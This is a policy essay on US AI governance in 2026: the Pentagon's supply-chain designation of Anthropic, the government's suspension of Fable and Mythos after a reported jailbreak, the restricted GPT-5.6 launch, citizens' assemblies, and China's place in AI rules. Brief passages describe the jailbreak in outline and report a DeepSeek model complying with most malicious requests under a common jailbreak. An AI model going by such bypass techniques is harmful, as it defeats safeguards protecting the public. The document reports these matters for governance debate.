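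In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

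On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind President Biden's AI order, to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply chain label treats Claude as a danger to the military, while the Defense Production Act is for goods that national defence needs.

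Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the President told every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, from 2010 and 2018, that let the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

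### Whether a supplier may refuse

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His argument is roughly that decisions about lawful military operations belong to elected officials, because voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress, which makes the laws those forces must obey. On this view, an unelected supplier that forbids some lawful operations takes some of those decisions for itself, so it should not be allowed to impose such limits.

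Anthropic never disputed that military decisions belong to the government, and Amodei said publicly on 26 February that they do. The premise that a supplier takes part in governing when it refuses to sell on certain terms is weak. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted sales of seven drugs so that American prisons could not use them for executions, but states kept the power to execute people and looked for other drugs and methods. Likewise, the Pentagon could still build autonomous weapons with another company's model or its own.

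Anthropic's limits were also weaker than the word "veto" implies, because they were promises in a contract. The company could not see how the military used Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model that the military had installed. If Anthropic found out that the Pentagon had broken the terms, it could complain or refuse to sell the Pentagon its next model.

The Pentagon's best evidence came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander who has to phone a company during an attack has less control than voters presumably expect. The Pentagon had good reason to reject that arrangement, but it could do so by buying from another company.

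Whether the government can buy elsewhere depends on how many suppliers there are. After several drug makers refused to supply prisons, some states went years without an execution. If only three companies could build the models a military needed, and all three refused the same use, they would in effect set national policy, even if none of them intended to. In February, the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. But frontier developers are few, and the case for letting them refuse freely will weaken if their number shrinks or they agree on common terms. The government's best course would then be to ask Congress for the power to compel supply, with limits on how the military could use it.

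The case for a free refusal also assumes that the company is free to refuse in practice. Hegseth's order would have driven away customers whose business with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Like any customer, the government can leave if it dislikes a seller's terms, but punishing the seller is a use of public power and needs a law that allows it. This gives Anthropic no authority over defence, but it means that the government, too, has to justify its conduct.

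### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have separate routes of appeal. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

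Lin also found that Hegseth had misused the 2010 statute, which covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The statute also gave Hegseth no power over contractors' unrelated business. The Pentagon's fear was hard to believe because Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and confirmed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

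The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the 2018 statute. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat continued use of Claude as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

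This argument has some merit. Judges know little about military systems, and a military may reasonably hesitate to rely on a supplier with strong views about its missions. But that hesitation only justifies buying from someone else, while the designation also keeps other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition at length.

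By late November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The September decision concerned a different statute, so it left Lin's ruling against the wider boycott in place.

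### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The conflict over releases began with Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. President Trump responded with an executive order on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other partners. Developers could also ask whether the framework would cover a model they were still developing, and they would choose the first partners together with officials.

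The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer can't sue officials for ignoring their own procedure.

Ten days later, long before the framework was ready, the administration turned to export-control law. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching Fable to the public.

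The Commerce Department's letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and said rival models could do this without a jailbreak.

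RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, gives a more alarming account. Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a jailbreak of Mythos that threatened national security, and the White House feared that China could gain access. Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it is a major investor in Anthropic, though it also builds its own models. Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth.

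Anthropic obeyed, and the administration let it restore both models on 1 July. The company had objected to the procedure but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted a process set out in statute, with clear rules and decisions based on technical facts.

Some observers suspected revenge for the Pentagon dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials were probably not very frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. That suspicion was reasonable in mid-June, but what happened to OpenAI two weeks later counts against it.

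### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone. On 26 June it instead launched the model to roughly 20 partners that the government had approved, according to The Next Web (2026). Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was acting at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

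Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the episode that the administration had not singled Anthropic out. OpenAI also had to wait, even though its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to the President's political operation.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, and may even have thought it sensible. But it must have noticed that officials had just taken a competitor's best models off the market in a single evening. The Supreme Court ruled on similar pressure in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors polite notices about titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and police officers later visited to ask what the distributors had done. The notices had no legal force, but the Court treated the scheme as censorship because distributors understood the threat behind it. Whether releasing an AI model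 counts as speech is unsettled, but companies in any industry can feel compelled to comply with a request if refusing looks dangerous enough.

### Licensing without a licensing law

Adam Conner argues in Lawfare and for the Center for American Progress that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did so alone. Officials now decide what standards a powerful model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, although Congress has passed no law giving them that job.

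Conner is most worried about abuse. An administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a model before an election. It could also hold back one company's model and clear one from a competitor that the president's family had invested in. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, but because the framework is secret, the public might not find out if one did.

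In October, Conner also asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

Critics on the right agree with much of this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which could eventually include changes to what a model may output.

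Just Security predicted in June that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme without a plausible basis in statute. The administration achieved much the same result as a permit scheme by means that courts have little power to review. Congress exempted most decisions under its 2018 export-control law from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything, so it had even less to challenge in court.

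The administration nevertheless had a serious case for acting fast. If a jailbreak had bypassed Mythos's safeguards, attackers could have used it the same night against a hospital or a bank, and Congress could not have passed a law in time. A mistaken restriction would also do limited damage, since customers lost Anthropic's two models for less than three weeks and the public waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6. Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) criticises the June order for doing too little, because it laid the groundwork for useful oversight but left participation voluntary.

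Officials who need to act quickly can be excused for doing so before they explain why, but they should still explain soon afterward. Some of the details in June were presumably too sensitive to publish, but officials could have shown those to a judge or a congressional committee in private.

The administration also had some warning, since Anthropic had announced Mythos in April. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed. He called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", a quote PYMNTS reprinted. His criticism may be partisan, but the administration could easily answer the charge of opacity by publishing its criteria.

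### Procedure and being right

The table compares what the government did in each case.

| | Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Withdrawal of Fable and Mythos | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Two procurement statutes; one court found misuse, another upheld the designation | Export-control law, with the effect of a domestic recall | No statute, only a request |
| Published reasons | Angry posts at once; a four-page memo that emerged in court | No specific reasons in the letter | No public standard for approval |
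| Right of appeal | 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon, then the courts | Very limited court review | No order to appeal against |
| Result by December | Military ban upheld, rehearing sought; wider boycott ruled unlawful | Access restored on 1 July | Broad launch cleared on 8 July |

The same elected president backed all three actions, so they had equal input legitimacy, the kind that comes from elections, but their procedures differed. The Pentagon's action was the most vindictive, yet it left Anthropic best able to defend itself. Anthropic used the lawsuit to obtain the memo behind the designation and test its claims. Michael had first said that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, and the Pentagon dropped that claim after Anthropic explained how its models work. Officials may well have had better reasons in June, but nobody outside the government could test them in the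 same way.

An elected government can therefore act without legitimate procedure, and the June actions would have this fault even if the danger was real. Officials would have issued the same directive after a lucky guess about a jailbreak as after careful testing. Guessing is riskier for officials when they have to show their evidence to someone who can overrule them.

In San Francisco, Lin upheld Anthropic's right to criticise the government without punishment, but she did not decide whether Claude is fit for autonomous weapons. If Anthropic is right that it isn't, and Claude would sometimes kill the wrong people, the Pentagon should listen. Anthropic may refuse to vouch for Claude in that role, but it has no authority over military decisions. Similarly, Anthropic may have been right in June that the jailbreak was trivial, but it had no authority to decide how much risk of hacking the public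 should bear.

Congress has that authority and could use it in both disputes. It could decide whether machines may kill without human approval and how far the government may use AI to watch Americans, so that "all lawful uses" would cover only uses legislators had considered. For releases, it could pass the FRONTIER Act. If that bill had been law on 12 June, Commerce would have had to show that the jailbreak posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and Anthropic could have used a hearing to present its evidence that other models could find the same flaws.

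## Whether citizens should decide directly

American voters elected a new Congress in November 2026 and will not elect another until 2028. Frontier AI may change a great deal before then. Some political theorists therefore want citizens to take part in the decisions directly. Citizens could vote in a referendum or serve in a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to study a question, deliberate, and make a recommendation or decision.

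### The case for a say between elections

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". They urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build institutions that would steer AI towards benefiting society. A month later Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and one of the main advocates of citizens' assemblies on technology, objected in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that society appeared in the statement only as a beneficiary, with no part in the work.

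The argument for letting citizens decide directly starts with the fact that nobody elected the developers. Officials do have a mandate, but elections are a poor way for voters to tell them what they want on AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 16% of Americans name AI as a policy priority, and that many trust neither party to handle it. People who vote on the cost of living give officials no guidance on AI, and even those who do vote on AI may find that no candidate offers what they want.

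Government policy also seems to differ from what most people want. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, writes that President Trump threatened to use "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against any frontier company that slowed its work. Austin also quotes Sam Altman's view that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI can do for them. Altman may be right, but the people who might suffer the harm should decide how much of it to accept.

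People who rank AI so low are not necessarily content to leave it to others, since they can dislike a policy and still vote on something that matters more to them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of the President's handling of AI.

### What the polls show

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, with margins of error from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

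| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question, in brief | Share wanting a slower pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research? | 55% stop or slow down |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
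| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or speed up? | 77% stop or slow down |

Every poll found a majority on the same side, including the Fox poll, which was taken before the summer's incidents. The size of that majority is much less certain. CBS and Quinnipiac asked about much the same thing within nine days of each other, but their results differed by 22 points, probably because Quinnipiac gave people a reason to slow down and CBS did not.

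Austin also cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause, but does not give the poll's sample, dates or wording. The pause covered both AI development and data centre construction, so some of the 63% may have supported it mainly because they were worried about their electricity bills.

Mentioning a drawback also changes people's answers. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether to slow down if that might mean falling behind other countries.

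People are even less clear about who should make the rules. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the most support for independent experts outside government and industry. These results need not conflict, since an agency can hire such experts. However, respondents can only pick from the options a pollster offers.

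The poll closest to this report's question needs the most caution. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public should decide AI's future and Silicon Valley billionaires should not. The pollsters worked for an organisation that had just been launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator whom the industry's super PAC opposed. Framing the choice as the public against billionaires also favours the public, because few people side with billionaires. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues.

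A poll cannot authorise anyone to act. Respondents give an opinion, often on a subject they have not studied, in answer to a question they did not write. They don't have to say how long a pause should last, which models it should cover or what they would give up for it. But a poll can be good evidence against a politician's claim that voters want faster progress, and it can give legislators a reason to take up a question they have avoided.

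### How a citizens' assembly works

An assembly tries to find out what people would think if they had time to study the question. Most assemblies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Organisers invite a large number of people at random. They hold a second lottery among those who accept, adjusted so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education. Members usually receive pay or expenses.
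2. The members spend several days learning about the subject. They read briefing papers and question scientists, officials and campaigners who disagree with one another.
3. They discuss the options in small groups, with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating.
4. They vote on specific recommendations, usually by secret ballot, and publish the results with their reasons.
5. A public body responds. It may have promised only a written reply, or it may have to hold a vote in parliament or a referendum.

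Taiwan used this method in 2024 against fraudulent online adverts, many of which used AI-generated fakes of famous people. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose a representative group of 447 people. They met in groups of ten with AI helping to facilitate, and an idea moved forward only if its proposer could convince the other nine. Within months the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify who pays for adverts.

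Selection by lot also limits the influence of industry money. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded DemNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, pointed out on the Denizen podcast that assembly members cannot seek re-election and have no campaigns to finance. A super PAC could not threaten them as Leading the Future threatened Bores, though a company might still try to influence them in other ways.

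### Ireland and France

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known citizens' assembly to have led to a change in the law. Ninety-nine citizens, chaired by a judge, spent five weekends on the subject in 2016 and 2017. Irish politicians had avoided it for decades, because the constitution banned abortion in almost all cases. The members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the choice. Of those voting, 64% recommended making abortion lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee largely agreed, and in a May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban.

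The assembly had no power to change anything. Irish law requires a referendum for any constitutional amendment, so the authority came from parliament and the voters. The members made it easier for politicians to act by showing that ordinary people could study the question and reach a clear answer.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had a worse outcome. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people worked out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them into effect directly. They made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on large dividends, and his government weakened or postponed many others. Parliament put some of the rest into a climate law in 2021. The members met again that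 year to grade the government's response and gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Macron and his parliament were elected, so they were entitled to disagree with 150 unelected people. Macron's mistake was to promise that they wouldn't. A government that intends to keep the final decision should say so at the start, so that members know they are advising.

### Landemore's two proposals

In August 2026, Landemore proposed using AI to consult the whole world about AI. She would prefer years of in-person meetings but fears there is no time. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June, and Google and Meta reported audiences of similar size. These companies could therefore put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people within a week. They would ask, for instance, what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Models from several companies would then combine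 the answers into a draft constitution for AI within months.

People would next discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Over several years, assemblies and referendums in each country would feed into a global citizens' assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

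The rapid consultation is the weakest part of the plan. The companies would own the platforms, hold the answers and build the models that summarise them. Landemore admits the models are not neutral, citing an Economist investigation that compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found their output often reflected more extreme values than the average person holds. Weinberg (2026) adds, in research for the Carnegie Endowment, that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI. Using several models and publishing every answer would help, but people who never use a chatbot would still have no part in the draft.

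Landemore wrote the second essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), with Tang after the heads of the leading companies had called for slower progress. The essay compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will take the hare if they doubt that the others will stay.

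Whether a company should slow down depends heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown everyone keeps to is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and holding back while any rival races is worth nothing. A company should hold back only if it sees more than a 30% chance that all its rivals will too. If it has five rivals and each is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so it should hold back. If each is only 75% likely to, the chance falls to about 24% and the company should race.

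Landemore and Tang argue that slowing AI down requires rivals to be able to check on one another and to have an observer whom every side believes, but does not require a world government. Evaluators chosen by the laboratories cannot reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

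Their argument depends on everyone preferring the stag, which here is a safe slowdown. A government that values winning the race more will race even when it fully trusts its rivals. President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which sounds like a preference for racing. An assembly also can't inspect data centres itself, though it could judge what inspectors reported, and perhaps how much risk to allow.

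### What developers have tried

Three developers have asked groups of the public how their AI should behave. Anthropic went furthest in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI, a project run with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions online, casting more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. Roughly half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The model did as well as a comparison model at language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

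Anthropic used the public's constitution only for research, although it later added a principle on disability from the project to the rules for its commercial models. Landemore notes that Anthropic relied on a small internal team, a few outside experts and input from the model for the long constitution it published in January 2026. In 2025 it had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries about their hopes for AI, so it is evidently able to consult people on a large scale.

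In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to design and test ways of gathering public views. OpenAI then set up a small staff team to build on their work. In 2025 it surveyed about 1,000 people and revised some of its rules for how models should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

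Meta ran the largest deliberations. In 2022, it and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Organisers polled participants before and after, and 82% recommended that Meta use the method for future decisions. Two later Community Forums, each with more than 1,000 people, discussed generative AI. In the first of these two, majorities supported letting a chatbot draw on past conversations as long as users knew. Meta said it would take the results into account but did not commit to following them.

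*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a scale, the Democracy Levels, for judging such efforts by how much power they transfer. At Level 0 an organisation decides alone, and at Level 1 it decides after hearing from a democratic process. At higher levels the process makes binding decisions, at first on questions the organisation selects. At Level 5, near the top, the process also controls the agenda and its own rules, and the organisation can no longer take its power back.

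All three companies' experiments belong at about Level 1. Anthropic's comes closest to a higher level, because participants' votes directly shaped a working model, but the company alone decided what to do with it. No company asked participants whether to train a more powerful model or how fast to proceed. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* similarly criticizes laboratories for setting the agenda and treating the results as advice. It adds that some laboratories filtered out people who knew little about AI, although those people will live with the technology too.

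A developer could move up the scale now by letting an assembly decide one real question, such as when a model must refuse to help with surveillance. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed a bolder step for OpenAI, which Democracy Without Borders describes as adding a worldwide citizens' assembly to the company's board or replacing the appointed directors with one. The assembly would have formal authority, but OpenAI's directors had that in 2023 and still lost to the employees and Microsoft.

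### Objections to assemblies

A few hundred randomly chosen people represent a country fairly well as a sample, though many people doubt they can speak for it. If 60% of the public holds a view, a random group of 99 has about a 98% chance of containing a majority for it. If the public splits 51 to 49, though, the group will have a majority for the less popular view about four times in ten. Larger assemblies reduce this error but don't fully correct for the many people who decline the invitation and may differ from those who accept in ways no one measured.

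Resembling the public doesn't give an assembly the right to make binding decisions for it. The 447 members of Taiwan's assembly resembled the population, but the population had not appointed them. A larger assembly would have the same problem. A parliament could solve it by delegating a specific decision to an assembly, as the law delegates verdicts to juries, or by putting the assembly's proposal to a referendum, as Ireland did. The United States has no national referendum, but about half the states, including California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, let citizens put a law on the ballot.

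Whoever writes the briefing for a citizens' assembly may steer its result. Organisers can limit this by having opposing sides approve the materials together, letting members call their own witnesses and publishing everything. That should work for most subjects, but frontier AI developers hold much of the evidence and can withhold it, as Anthropic did with METR's findings, so no choice of witnesses will give members all of it. An assembly would need a legal right to see such evidence, or at least to hear from evaluators who had seen it.

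Assemblies are too slow to handle a jailbreak or a runaway agent, and their members could not diagnose one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* sensibly concludes that assemblies should deliberate about values and how much risk society is prepared to bear. Few members will understand how a model works, but most can judge, with help, whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is worth accepting for a faster cure for cancer. An assembly could recommend a limit on risk, Congress could enact it, and officials could apply it within hours. The limit would still need regular review, because an assembly that takes nine months may be answering questions about models that developers have already replaced.

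An assembly cannot enforce its own decisions, however it is designed. A legislature can pass a law that obliges it to vote on the recommendations by a set date. Such a law would have given France's members more than a president's promise. Outside pressure also matters. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises the debate for centring on deliberation and selection by lot, and prefers a view of politics based on "contentious publics". An assembly disbands after it reports, while a union or protest movement can keep up the pressure. Macron set up the climate convention after months of street protests, and Irish campaigners had fought the abortion ban for decades.

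A global assembly would have no legislature that could be required to act on its recommendations. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent assembly that was then being set up, with climate as its first subject, so it is feasible for such a body to meet and deliberate. Landemore suggests that countries that refuse to join her AI process could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips and computing power. The threat of losing these might persuade a country that needs them. But the United States already has most of them and China is building its own, so the two governments that matter most to the pace of frontier AI would have the least to lose by ignoring the assembly.

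## Whether China should have a say

The usual reason for including China is that its government could ignore a limit on frontier AI that it had no part in setting, just as it could ignore a citizens' assembly. Another reason is that China's 1.4 billion people would suffer from an AI catastrophe like everyone else, which supports giving a say to the Chinese public and not only to the government.

The first reason to give China a say is practical. Suppose the United States forbade its developers to train models beyond a certain level of capability, and Chinese developers were three months behind. They could reach that level three months after the Americans did, so the American limit would delay the danger by only that long. If they then let anyone download the model, as Chinese developers often do, no government could withdraw it. A lasting limit therefore needs China's cooperation. But this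 doesn't give China a right to a say, and the reason would disappear if Chinese developers fell ten years behind.

The moral reason for giving people in China a say would be just as strong if China had no AI industry. Under the all-affected principle, a shopkeeper in Chengdu has the same claim to a say as the Kenyan farmer in the release case. But the claim belongs to the shopkeeper, who never chose the Chinese government and may not want it to make the claim for them.

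### How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to several months or more. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the American models at least several months ahead, but says such estimates are uncertain.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, argues that the gap between American and Chinese AI has practically closed. It cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which uses scores from a public site where people pick the better of two models' answers. The top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, which means people would prefer the American answer about 55% of the time. Huxiu also calls this a 2.7% gap, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. People comparing chatbot answers may also not notice which model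 is better at tasks such as hacking into a bank.

Chinese developers are much further behind in computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much AI computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. US export controls keep the best chips, and the best machines for making them, out of China.

Anthropic thinks Chinese developers have kept up by using smuggled chips, data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. It accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has an interest in playing down their talent, though it calls their researchers world-class. Its claim about smuggling has some support, since American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

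If the United States leads China by less than a year, it can't slow down alone for the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research without losing its lead. The lead might last a little longer than the current gap, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from during a slowdown.

Forecasts of the gap differ even more. Anthropic thinks stricter controls could produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think China could lead the world in large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

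### China's own rules

China regulates public AI services more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that can influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage anyone to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. That month, officials published a non-binding safety framework that lists loss of human control among the dangers of AI.

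The 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered an incident like OpenAI's, which happened during training and testing. They also focus more on what people may read than on what a model might do by itself.

Few Chinese developers publish safety test results. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had released any as of 2025, and none had released results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI, the American government's testing body, found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

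The Chinese government can act quickly against a company. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial technology firm Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest ever, two days before trading was due to begin. If Beijing agreed to a limit on frontier AI, it could probably impose that limit on its own developers more easily than an American president could, because the president would need Congress's approval.

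### A government its people did not choose

One objection to including China is that its government can't speak for its people. China has no competitive national elections, and someone who campaigned against the government's AI policy could end up in prison. Buchanan and Keohane argue that state consent isn't enough for legitimacy because some governments don't represent their people. So the Chinese government's signature on an agreement would not show that the Chinese people had authorised it.

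But excluding the Chinese government would not give its people a better representative, because American officials, whom they did not choose either, would then decide how much danger they should face. On catastrophic risk, the government's interests are also fairly close to its people's, because a disaster would kill officials too and might end their rule.

The danger of censorship and surveillance comes from the Chinese government itself. Its views should therefore carry some weight on how much risk of a model escaping human control is acceptable, but none on what a model outside China may say about Tiananmen Square. A global citizens' assembly could hear from Chinese people more directly, though its Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government.

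A related worry is that a seat would make a repressive government look like a respectable author of world rules. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities, and fears that better AI would let a government repress people with far fewer human enforcers. Beijing would advertise its part in an agreement, but it already has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, so an AI treaty would add little to its standing. American presidents also signed arms agreements with the Soviet Union for decades, and few people thought this meant they approved of its labour camps.

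There is more reason to worry about what the talks would cover. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprints an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article sensibly proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which incidents to report. It also mentions that deepfakes may damage social trust. Deepfakes are a real problem, but a government that punishes its critics for spreading rumours should not help decide what counts as a rumour in other countries. American negotiators can refuse to discuss such subjects and still discuss models that escape control.

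### The risk of cheating

China might also sign a limit and secretly break it. American developers would then slow down while Chinese ones continued, which could be worse than no agreement. Cheating might be easier to hide in China, which has no free press or independent courts to expose it.

Beijing has reasons to distrust Washington as well. The US administration keeps its framework for powerful models secret, and a new president can abandon a predecessor's agreements, as President Trump did in 2018 with the Iran nuclear deal.

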